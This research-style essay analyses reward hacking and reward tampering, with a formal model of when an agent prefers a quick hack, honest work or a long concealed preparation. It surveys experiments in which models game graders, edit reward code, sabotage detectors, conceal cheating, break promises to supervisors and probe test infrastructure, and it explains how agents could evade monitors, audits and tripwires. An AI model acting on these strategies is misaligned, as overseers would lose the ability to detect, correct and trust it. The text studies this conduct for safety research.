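Noticing a plan helps only if someone stops it in time. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that AI systems in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their logs and written reasoning, which made their misbehavior much easier to notice. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system took less than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But the run continued for another 2.5 hours before anyone ended it. Response times also matter for the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, where the alerts go back to May.

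The formula can take account of such delays. If the agent can complete r more steps between the moment someone notices it and the moment someone stops it, only the first n − r steps give people a useful chance:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʳ

Suppose d is 2 percent and r is 50. People stop a 200-step plan in time 95 percent of the time, so the delay hardly matters. They notice a 60-step plan 70 percent of the time, but early enough to stop it only 18 percent of the time. The hopeful view therefore works best for plans that are long compared with the time people take to react. Because software agents can act within seconds, a plan with hundreds of steps could fit into one afternoon.

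People may also dismiss real alerts by mistake. If they dismiss half of them at random, the chance that a given step raises an alert they act on falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. With no delay, they would still stop 87 percent of 200-step plans. Their mistakes probably won't be random, though. A manager who trusts a particular project may dismiss every alert about it, and a plan within that project would then be no more likely to be stopped than one the monitor never recognized.

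All of this assumes the records are accurate. Rein argues that developers should stop taking this for granted, treat what an AI system writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record its behavior as carefully as any other critical part of their security. An agent with a long plan has more reason to interfere with records than one attempting a quick hack, because it has to stay hidden longer. But interfering is another step that someone could notice.

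### Tripwires

Developers could deliberately leave weaknesses in a system for an agent to find, rather than wait for it to leave a trace. Amodei and colleagues proposed this in 2016 and called the weaknesses "trip wires". Each would be a plausible weakness that an agent could exploit but would leave alone if its values were correct. Developers would monitor the trip wires and stop the agent immediately if it used one. This was one of about ten ideas that Amodei and colleagues offered for dealing with reward hacking. They did not expect it to solve the problem, but hoped it would reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis.

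Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize and avoid the trap, then do less obvious harm elsewhere. This is a bigger problem for durable tampering than for quick hacks. Suppose the warehouse owners leave a file unlocked that appears to control the robot's reward. A robot that takes every easy opportunity will edit the file on the first day, but one that aims to secure its reward for decades has a reason to leave it alone even if it doesn't suspect a trap, because it would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain from one day of extra reward.

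In an example with invented numbers, the owners start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the robot is a quick hacker and a 1 percent chance that it is preparing to tamper durably. A quick hacker would take the bait 95 percent of the time, a preparing robot 5 percent of the time, and any other robot never. If the robot leaves the file alone, the chance that it is a quick hacker falls to about 0.6 percent, while the chance that it is preparing stays at about 1 percent. The test would therefore give the owners strong evidence against quick hacking but almost no evidence about durable tampering.

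If the robot did edit the file, the owners would learn much more. They would have caught it trying to tamper early, and in a place where it could do no damage. Catching it early matters because, as Amodei and colleagues note, an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop.

### What outside reviewers have found

Real monitoring has to handle all of these problems at once, and outsiders have only recently begun to examine how well it does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main question was whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. An agent preparing for durable tampering might need something very similar. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal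 models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told METR how they monitored these models.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. In a later progress report, METR (2026) added that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. This is good evidence that larger and longer schemes are easier to expose. But an active investigation goes beyond routine monitoring, and a company usually needs a reason to start one. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

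METR openly described the exercise's limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and each could remove non-public information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought the company might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was. Another METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), covered the *Risk Report* of August 2026. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less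 to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They judged Anthropic's case for its monitoring using only the internal version of the company's report, and did not run tests of the monitoring like those METR ran at OpenAI. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

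Their doubts matter because much of Anthropic's argument rests on not having seen anything worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight the company relies on. If so, the absence of any sign of serious plotting is good evidence that there isn't any. Otherwise, the company is like someone whose monitor has flagged nothing for 200 steps and who doesn't know how many plans it would miss. The company lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

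The reviewers attribute the low risk to today's agents mostly lacking the ability to finish a long and well-hidden plan. If so, these agents would do little lasting damage even if no one were watching. Their good safety record is therefore weak evidence that monitoring would catch an agent that could finish such a plan.

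## When preparing pays better than a quick hack

The hopes for monitoring and the fears about takeover both depend on a reward-seeker pursuing a long plan. Some people think it would just take the nearest shortcut. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a newcomer's question on a discussion site, asks why a superintelligent agent would turn the world into paperclips to earn reward when it could simply raise the reward number. The post suggests that changing the number directly would be the fastest and surest method, so advanced AI might usually fail by "bricking" itself, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything else. Cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem", named after a famously lazy film character, similarly holds that a superintelligent AI won't take on any task harder than hacking its own reward.

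If this is right, a dangerous agent is harmless only because it is tempted by a reward that is easy to seize, and engineers who secured the reward would remove that protection.

An agent might plausibly take a shortcut to its reward, but it is less clear that it would then stop. As Cohen pointed out, a hack brings lasting reward only if nobody undoes it, and owners tend to switch off unresponsive machines. The agent would remain inert only if it considered just the near future or expected nobody to interfere. Developers would also discard designs that disable themselves and try others, so this kind of failure would not protect anyone for long.

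The agent would have no reason to plan an edit to its own forecasts that made it feel certain the reward would last forever, though a defender of the view might suggest this as an even lazier shortcut. It would have to decide on the edit using its current forecasts, and according to those, the edit would bring no extra reward and would not stop the repair crew from coming. It might still make such an edit by accident while changing its code.

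### Three strategies

A small model shows how the choice depends on patience and the risk of discovery. It comes from no published source, and its numbers are only illustrative. The agent chooses one of three strategies at the start:

- **Honest work** pays r per step forever.
- **A quick hack** pays R per step from the first step, but at each step there is a chance h₁ that someone stops the agent.
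- **Preparation** pays r per step for n steps, with a chance d at each step that someone notices. If nobody does, the agent then tampers and earns R per step, with a much smaller chance h₂ per step that someone stops it.

Being stopped ends all reward. With a discount factor γ, the values of the strategies are:

Honest work = r / (1 − γ)

Quick hack = R / (1 − γ(1 − h₁))

Preparation = r(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q) + qⁿ · R / (1 − γ(1 − h₂)), where q = γ(1 − d)

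The factor q makes later steps of preparation count for less, both because they are further in the future and because someone may have stopped the agent by then. The first part of the last formula is the reward the agent receives while it prepares. The second is the reward it expects from tampering, reduced by the delay and by the chance that it is stopped first.

In the table, r is 1, R is 10, h₁ is 20 percent, h₂ is 0.1 percent, and preparation takes 50 steps.

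| Discount factor | Chance of discovery per preparatory step | Honest work | Quick hack | Preparation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 percent | 10 | 35.7 | 8.6 | Quick hack |
| 0.99 | 2 percent | 100 | 48.1 | 227 | Preparation |
| 0.99 | 5 percent | 100 | 48.1 | 58 | Honest work |
| 0.99 | 10 percent | 100 | 48.1 | 12 | Honest work |
| 0.9999 | 2 percent | 10,000 | 50 | 3,326 | Honest work |

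With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for half a percent of its full value, so the agent takes the shortcut, as the first view predicts. Nothing its owners do afterwards would deter it, because even if they always stopped the hack after one step, the agent would collect 10 at once, as much as it expects from all future honest work.

The agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has more to lose from a quick hack, which would last about five steps on average and make it lose all later reward. Preparation is worth more than twice as much as honest work, even though the cumulative detection formula gives the agent a 64 percent chance of being caught before it tampers, because tampering is worth about 910 if the agent gets that far. Honest work becomes the better choice only when the chance of discovery reaches about 3.8 percent per step, at which point 85 percent of such plans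 would fail.

The reassuring result in the last row depends on the model's assumption that no one ever switches off an honest agent. Under that assumption, an extremely patient agent prefers the safety of honest work to the risk of preparing. Real owners, however, replace their systems for ordinary reasons. If an honest or preparing agent also had a 0.1 percent chance per step of being retired, a perfectly patient agent would value honest work at 1,000 and preparation at about 3,500.

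The agent in the model also chooses only once, but in practice it could reconsider. Preparation becomes more attractive as it goes on, because fewer risky steps remain. In the second row, the value of preparing rises from 227 at the start to about 680 with ten steps left. In the third row, the agent wouldn't begin a 50-step plan, but it would continue one with 38 steps left. So if an honest agent's normal job happened to give it the first 12 things the plan required, such as passwords and a spare server, it could gain a reason to start preparing.

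### What happens when owners catch quick hacks

If careless owners have only a 1 percent chance per step of stopping a quick hack, the hack is worth about 503 and the agent chooses it. This assumes that the discount factor is still 0.99 and the chance of discovery during preparation is still 2 percent. If the owners improve their checks until the chance of stopping the hack passes about 3.4 percent per step, the agent switches to preparation.

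The owners would then see far fewer but worse incidents. When owners are careless, a quick hack lasts 100 steps on average. Only 36 percent of preparing agents succeed, but those that do keep their tampered reward for 1,000 steps on average, so the expected number of tampered steps rises from 100 to about 364. Better checks on quick hacks help on balance only if owners also get better at noticing preparation, or if the agents are too impatient to prepare.

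Noticing preparation is harder because a preparing agent initially does the same work as an honest one. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions, uses the term "instrumental reward-seeking" for a model that pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Suppose the owners have caught all the quick hackers and believe there is a 10 percent chance that a given agent is preparing. After 50 steps without an alarm, that chance has fallen only to about 4 percent, and by then a preparing agent would be ready to tamper.

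A preparing agent would probably avoid small hacks too. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) models an agent that maximizes r − λd, where r is the reward it secures, d is the probability that an evaluator detects what it did, and λ is the weight it puts on being caught. Each additional unit of reward raises d by at least as much as the last. The agent therefore takes reward until the added expected harm from detection equals the added reward. In a hypothetical case where d = r², an agent with a λ of 1 takes a reward of 0.5 and has a 25 percent chance of being detected. With a λ of 10, it takes 0.05 and the chance falls to 0.25 percent. An agent halfway through a plan worth hundreds of units has a very large λ, so it hacks very little and leaves the evaluator almost nothing to detect.

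Owners could also raise the reward for honest work. In the second row of the table, honest work overtakes preparation once its reward reaches about 2.7 per step, well short of the 10 from tampering. Redwood Research's proposal for satisfying cheap AI preferences adds the useful condition that developers should do so only as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously, which gives the agent more to lose. But the necessary reward rises as the agent gets better at hiding. If the chance of discovery were 0.5 percent per step, the reward for honest work would have to be about 6.6.

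### When training does the choosing

These calculations describe an agent that compares its options, but training can produce similar behavior in an agent that never does. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes agents that are rewarded for accomplishing a mission and penalized when an imperfect monitor detects that they broke a safety rule. If breaking the rules brings more expected reward than following them, even after penalties, training can favor agents that treat the rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what their developers want.

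One way to write the condition uses M for the mission reward, C for the penalty and d for the chance of detection. If breaking the rules raises the chance of success from p to p′, violations pay when

(p′ − p) · M > d · C

If breaking the rules raises an agent's chance of success from 40 to 90 percent, and the penalty for being caught is twice the reward, the agent gains on average by breaking them unless the monitor detects at least 25 percent of violations. A monitor that detects 40 percent at the start of training therefore deters violations. But the agent will try many variations, and training will reinforce those that escape detection. Once the detection rate drops below 25 percent, the agent gains by breaking the rules. This is why Baum argues that more training can make an agent less safe, and that better monitors lead to a cat-and-mouse game that people might not be able to risk losing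 even once.

The three-strategy model holds d, the chance of discovery per step, fixed, but training could change it. If training lowered d from 5 percent to 2 percent, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would switch from honest work to preparation. Training strengthens only what an agent has already done, so it is more likely to teach hiding, which the agent can practice on small violations every day, than the whole plan.

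Baum also argues that reward can favor motivated reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning. Reasoning that excuses a violation leads to the rewarded action, so training can strengthen both the reasoning and the action. This weakens the case that learned values would stop a long plan, since an agent that has learned to excuse each violation would refuse less often. Extra training in good behavior might not help, because an agent that can tell such training apart from ordinary tasks could learn to follow the rules only during that training.

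Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out which tasks would lead an agent to conceal cheating. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is impossible. A penalty cancels the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. Concealed cheating then beats open cheating if the drop in the chance of detection outweighs the extra effort of concealment. It also beats honest work if the agent thinks the task is likely enough to be unsolvable, and in one of Hochberg's examples a probability of 8 percent is enough. On tasks the agent is confident it can solve, the same penalty restores honest work, so developers who look mainly at those tasks would think the penalty had worked. Concealed cheating may also be so rare at first that the penalty seems to work on every task.

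Larger fines increase the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. They eliminate concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks only if the monitor flags it more often than it flags honest behavior, and even then the fine in Hochberg's example has to be more than 8.7 times the reward. Removing the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw it exploits, never favors concealment in the model, but developers can repair only the flaws they know about.

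Some experimental evidence suggests that a monitor's blind spots matter more than its average accuracy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares real monitors with simulated ones that have access to the true answer but get a random share of cases wrong. The simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit errors that fall at random. With the 90 percent monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, even though the model solved only about 35 percent of the problems. Nobody has such a monitor in practice, because it requires already knowing which attempts are hacks.

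Economists have long studied the same problem in people, and their standard answer is that rare inspections are enough if the punishment is severe. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, find that this can work for AI agents, whose developers set the penalty. It works only if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. In their model, stronger auditing also makes agents that still break the rules hide more, so the share of them that get caught can fall.

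Durable tampering threatens all of these conditions. An agent that controls the logs can erase evidence, one with enough access can find out when audits happen, and one that has taken over the reward process can avoid penalties delivered through it. Deterrence therefore has to work while the agent is still preparing.

An agent that cares only about one task has less to lose than the agents in the three-strategy model. Gans and Holden point out that if detection only cancels the task's reward, then on an impossible task a violation with no other downside is never worse for the agent than stopping without a reward. They and Hochberg suggest rewarding agents for stopping. Hochberg proposes that developers check some reports that a task is impossible, since otherwise the agent might collect the reward without trying.

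Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a method that doesn't depend on making hacks unrewarding. When a monitor detects a hack, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This can also remove hacks the monitor missed, while leaving the model able to do the intended task. They have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

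### How far ahead a trained model looks

The discount factor in the table is the agent's own, and developers can't simply read it from their training software. A model trained on short tasks might learn to care about the distant future, and one trained on long tasks might learn short-term habits.

Episode length still matters for an agent that counts every step of its episode equally and nothing after it. With the table's rewards and a 2 percent chance of discovery per preparatory step, such an agent would choose the quick hack in episodes of up to 49 steps, honest work in episodes of 50 to 56 steps, and preparation in episodes of 57 to about 3,500 steps. An agent can therefore have a reason to prepare even if it never looks past its current task. Developers might also lengthen an agent's horizon by revising rewards weeks later, once they know how the work turned out. That would teach it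 to plan better but also reward actions whose benefits arrive late.

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested with the blocked camera, replaces the agent's horizon in training with the overseer's. It credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The approval score must not depend on the action's actual outcome. In the researchers' experiments, multi-step hacking returned when it did.

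The MONA paper uses a causal influence diagram to prove that its method changes an agent's incentives. When an ordinary agent acts, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent may try to fool the overseer about its present action, but it gains nothing by setting up a hack for later.

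In one experiment, a Gemini model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan would perform, and a monitor checked the rewritten text for references to it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to secretly encode the nationality in the rewritten application and use it in the decision. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, because the rewriting step received no credit for the accuracy of the decision.

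In the three-strategy model, training of this kind corresponds to a discount factor of 0. Preparation is then worth 1, the same as honest work, but a quick hack is worth 10. The approval score would have to lower the hack's value by more than 9 to make it worth less than honest work, which it can do only if the overseer recognizes the hack when it happens. MONA therefore replaces a problem of long plans with one of single actions. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an improvement because single actions are usually easier to judge.

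MONA can't guarantee that an agent won't make long plans, since a model may bring long-term aims from earlier training. It also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when they thought the risks of long plans were still limited. Redwood Research describes a related kind of AI, a "return-on-the-action seeker", that might arise without such a method. It optimizes for a single action instead of a whole episode, so it may be less likely to attempt a takeover, though it would normally be just as useful.

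The biggest disagreement is over whether reward-seekers would care about rewards beyond the current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, a LessWrong essay, uses this question to distinguish two kinds. An on-episode reward-seeker wants only the reward that will reinforce what it is doing now. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for a broader "self", such as every copy of the model with the same weights. The second kind is more dangerous because its copies would probably cooperate and might behave well in tests to stay in use. An on-episode reward-seeker loses nothing if it is withdrawn from use, so the prospect of withdrawal gives it no reason to hide.

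Some of what happens before reinforcement learning encourages a model to see all its copies as one self. People write about an AI model as one being with one name, and developers train it to have a consistent character. If the model thinks of itself this way when it first begins to seek reward, it may want reward for all its copies.

Training would work against this motive when episodes affect each other. In the essay's example, a model finishes each task and then enters a separate episode that rewards it for honestly explaining what it did. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might hide a hack there so that developers don't fix the flaw and other copies can keep using it. It would then score badly on the explanation, and training would weaken the behavior. That might make the model care only about the current episode, which could be a small change because the two motives are so similar. Or the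 model might learn to act as though it cared only about the current episode, and wait. If episodes never affect each other, training may not change the motive at all.

The essay gives a 55 percent chance that a near-future reward-seeker would be on-episode, 25 percent that it would be beyond-episode and protect its motives in this way, and 20 percent that it would be beyond-episode but not protect them. These are personal estimates, and they apply only if training produces a reward-seeker. The preparing agent in the table most resembles the 25 percent group, though on-episode reward-seekers could also prepare if their episodes were long enough.

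The proportions could also change after training. Developers reject models that fail their tests, which favors the models that hide best. An on-episode reward-seeker might also start caring about later episodes from reading notes that other copies left for it. This could happen while the model is in use, after developers have finished most of their testing.

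## Experiments on whether trained models seek reward and tamper with it

How far ahead a reward-seeker looks matters only if training produces reward-seekers, and Turner's argument gives reasons to doubt that it does. Language models have gamed their graders in many experiments, but a model can do this without seeking reward. If the warehouse robot edits the program that counts parcels, it may be seeking the higher number, it may be repeating an action that training reinforced, with no further aim, or it may have taken "get the count up" as permission to edit the program.

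These explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change. If the robot learned that its owners had started rewarding clean floors instead, a reward-seeker would stop editing the program and sweep, while a robot acting from habit would keep editing. A robot that had misread its instructions would stop once someone told it that edits weren't allowed. But a reward-seeker might also stop if it expected the owners to start penalizing edits, so that result would be hard to interpret.

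### Models that learned to cheat in training

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a sequence of tasks that it could game in increasingly blatant ways. It first earned reward for agreeing with users' political views. Later, it could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then tested it on a task it had never trained on, in which they asked how many training steps it had taken and gave it access to a mock-up of the code that computed its reward.

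In 32,768 trials, the model trained on the whole sequence edited its reward 45 times, or about once in every 730 trials. In 7 of those cases, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, it tampered less often but didn't stop completely.

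The model must have learned something more general than a narrow habit, such as a readiness to do whatever raises the score, because flattering users and rewriting code have almost nothing in common as actions. That readiness could be a wish for reward or just a broad habit, and 45 cases are too few to tell which. The 7 attempts at concealment were the closest this experiment came to tampering meant to last, but they took only a few extra edits in the same session.

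MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for a similar spread using tasks from the company's real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reward on tasks where such cheats worked. One cheat made a program quit early with a code that the test software would treat as success. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways, such as reasoning privately about harmful goals while claiming to have good ones. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

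Weakening a detector is one step an agent would need to take before durable tampering, and nobody had rewarded the model for it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model did this so it could keep cheating.

The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. This fits Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on the model's reasoning when it receives the reward. Rewarding a model for cheating with permission is less likely to teach it that it is a system that breaks rules.

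In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest how small shortcuts could lead to larger ones. A model that is rewarded for enough of them may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then look for ways to satisfy the evaluator alone. One experiment that fits this idea is *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, which used 8,993 tasks written by a language model. Training on hacks that did minor harm greatly increased hacking on more serious tasks. But the prompts stated how the reward would be calculated, so the model didn't have to work this out.

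Models that learn to cheat about equally well can also differ in how often they do it unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. Both models found about 35 percent of the exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 percent.

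### Models that grade their own work

The simplest way to give a model control of its reward is to let it assign the reward itself. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, did this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models learned to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run used one of three arrangements:

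- **Control:** an outside measure of accuracy set the reward, and the model gave no grade.
- **Honest:** the model graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was its reward.

The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade matters most. The model saw the same prompts in both, so any difference must come from the grade's effect on the reward. In the Selfgrade version of the summarization task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control version.

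The model overgraded its summaries even without control of the reward. Its average grade exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55 under the Honest arrangement and 0.92 under Selfgrade, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. On film reviews, where a right answer is easier to recognize, the gap under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75 percent of the answers right, so a model can inflate its grades while still doing the task.

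Africa and Ting also proved that inflating the grade is the best policy in an idealized version of their setting. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 per step, while inflating the grade is always possible and earns 1. Inflating the grade now instead of working gains the agent at least 0.8, whatever its discount factor. The agent doesn't need patience because inflating the grade takes no preparation and nobody will take the grade away.

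The experiment shows that training can easily create a habit of inflating grades. Each high grade brought a high reward, so the training algorithm, REINFORCE, made high grades more common, and it would have done so even if the model had no idea what a reward was. Finding evidence that the trained models wanted reward would have required testing whether they sought control of other rewards, which the researchers did not do.

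### Gridworlds with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote a well-known set of small grid puzzles as text for language models to play. In some of these puzzles, the score the agent observes differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal, the reward or the safety rules.

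Several models earned much more observed reward than hidden reward. In a tomato-watering puzzle where one tile makes every tomato look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in hidden reward. In a small boat race, it stepped back and forth between two cells instead of following the track. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but continued to do so.

Another puzzle gives better evidence about motive. A shortcut runs through a hazard, and the grid shows whether a supervisor is present to penalize agents for taking it. An agent that understood this and wanted reward would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. All four models took it whether or not the supervisor was present, which suggests that they hadn't understood the penalty. Misunderstanding can also produce apparently good behavior. One Qwen model scored well on a test of whether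 agents resist interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. After walking into the tile and being interrupted, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

Unclear instructions explain part of the bad behavior. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. But a version of Qwen that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without being told the goal, so the scores also depend on how well each model worked out the task.

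The researchers then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward, which widened the gap between observed and hidden reward. The models started out good enough to find a rewarding routine quickly, and training locked in that routine before they discovered a safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem. The behavior looks like a habit, and the result supports Turner's point that training can strengthen only what a model has done.

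### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested for reward-seeking more directly. They changed what models believed their grader rewarded and checked whether the models' behavior followed. To change these beliefs, they trained the models on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks that treated the grader's preferences as fact. They avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognize the test and respond as it thought the testers wanted.

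In one version, the documents concerned a choice of programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that its grader likes comprehensions and starts using them, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred comprehensions while users preferred loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

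grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

For example, if the first copy used comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users over the grader would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a further check on two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33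 points in the original model to 86 in the reward-hacking one. The gap changed much less for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had judged to have learned hacking less thoroughly.

The main results come from checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model became more likely to side with the grader as training went on. Its preferences between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so training had not just made it more responsive to authority in general.

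They also tested honesty. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
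|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The two copies differed only in what the documents had taught them, so neither a fixed habit of breaking promises nor a misunderstanding of the promise can explain the late checkpoint's results. This is the best evidence so far that training by reward can make a model's behavior depend on what it believes will be rewarded.

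The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Turner, whose "reward optimizer" would leave its task unfinished to get reward. In the promise test, a model that broke its promise also finished its task. The test of programming style comes closer to contradicting Turner, since a preference for one kind of list doesn't affect whether the code works, but the model still did what the user asked in other respects.

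Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition of reward-seeking, which includes seeking reward as a means to another goal. This instrumental kind would be more likely to lead to a long preparation phase, but their method can't distinguish it from wanting the grader's approval for its own sake. The method also measures how the model responds to a grader in the present task, without offering it a chance to give up reward now for more later.

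The researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested and acknowledge that the documents might have favored one authority in some way they missed. The checkpoints also had no safety training, unlike the version of o3 that customers used.

Other evidence suggests that models pay attention to their graders even without invented documents. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, early and late checkpoints looked for or opened the grader's files in up to a third of runs. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Fable 5 distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to hack. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model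 behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

### When clearer instructions stop the cheating

Other behavior that looks like reward-seeking may depend on a few words in the prompt. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeats a test in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a very strong program. According to the prompt, the test measured "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. The computer also had a chess engine, a program that could choose moves for the model. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final answers.

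Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that required the judgments and decisions to come from the model's own thinking but did not specifically forbid engines. Astra read the definition at the start of all five games, never used the engine and lost every time. In a further test, Hoang only replaced "ability" with "own reasoning" in the prompt, and Astra used the engine in one of 10 games. This wording was one of the most successful of the 41 that Hoang had tried, but the 10 games were new.

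Hoang argues that Astra may have counted available tools as part of its ability, much as a carpenter's ability includes using a saw. Astra's losses support this, because a model that cared only about the score in the prompt would have kept using the engine rather than lose and earn nothing. But Astra may have stopped using the engine because it suspected that a hidden grader would penalize it, which the experiment can't rule out. It is also unclear why Astra didn't mention the engine in the original test. If it believed the engine was allowed, it had no reason to hide it, though it may not have thought the engine worth mentioning.

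Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, objected that searching for the right wording afterwards doesn't help someone who has to rely on the model and needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. So even if the cheating came from a misreading, it could still be dangerous.

Explicitly banning cheating doesn't always prevent it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and all 1,518 runs were checked individually. A model proves that it has broken into a system in these tasks by finding hidden text called a flag. When the instructions didn't warn against cheating, 37.1 percent of the apparent successes involved it, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the files that ran the test.

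The strictest instructions, which listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the anti-cheating prompts. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. The reduction suggests that much of the original cheating depended on what the models thought was allowed, or on whether they expected punishment. The remaining cheating is hard to explain as a misreading of the instructions, but a strong habit or a wish to pass could explain it.

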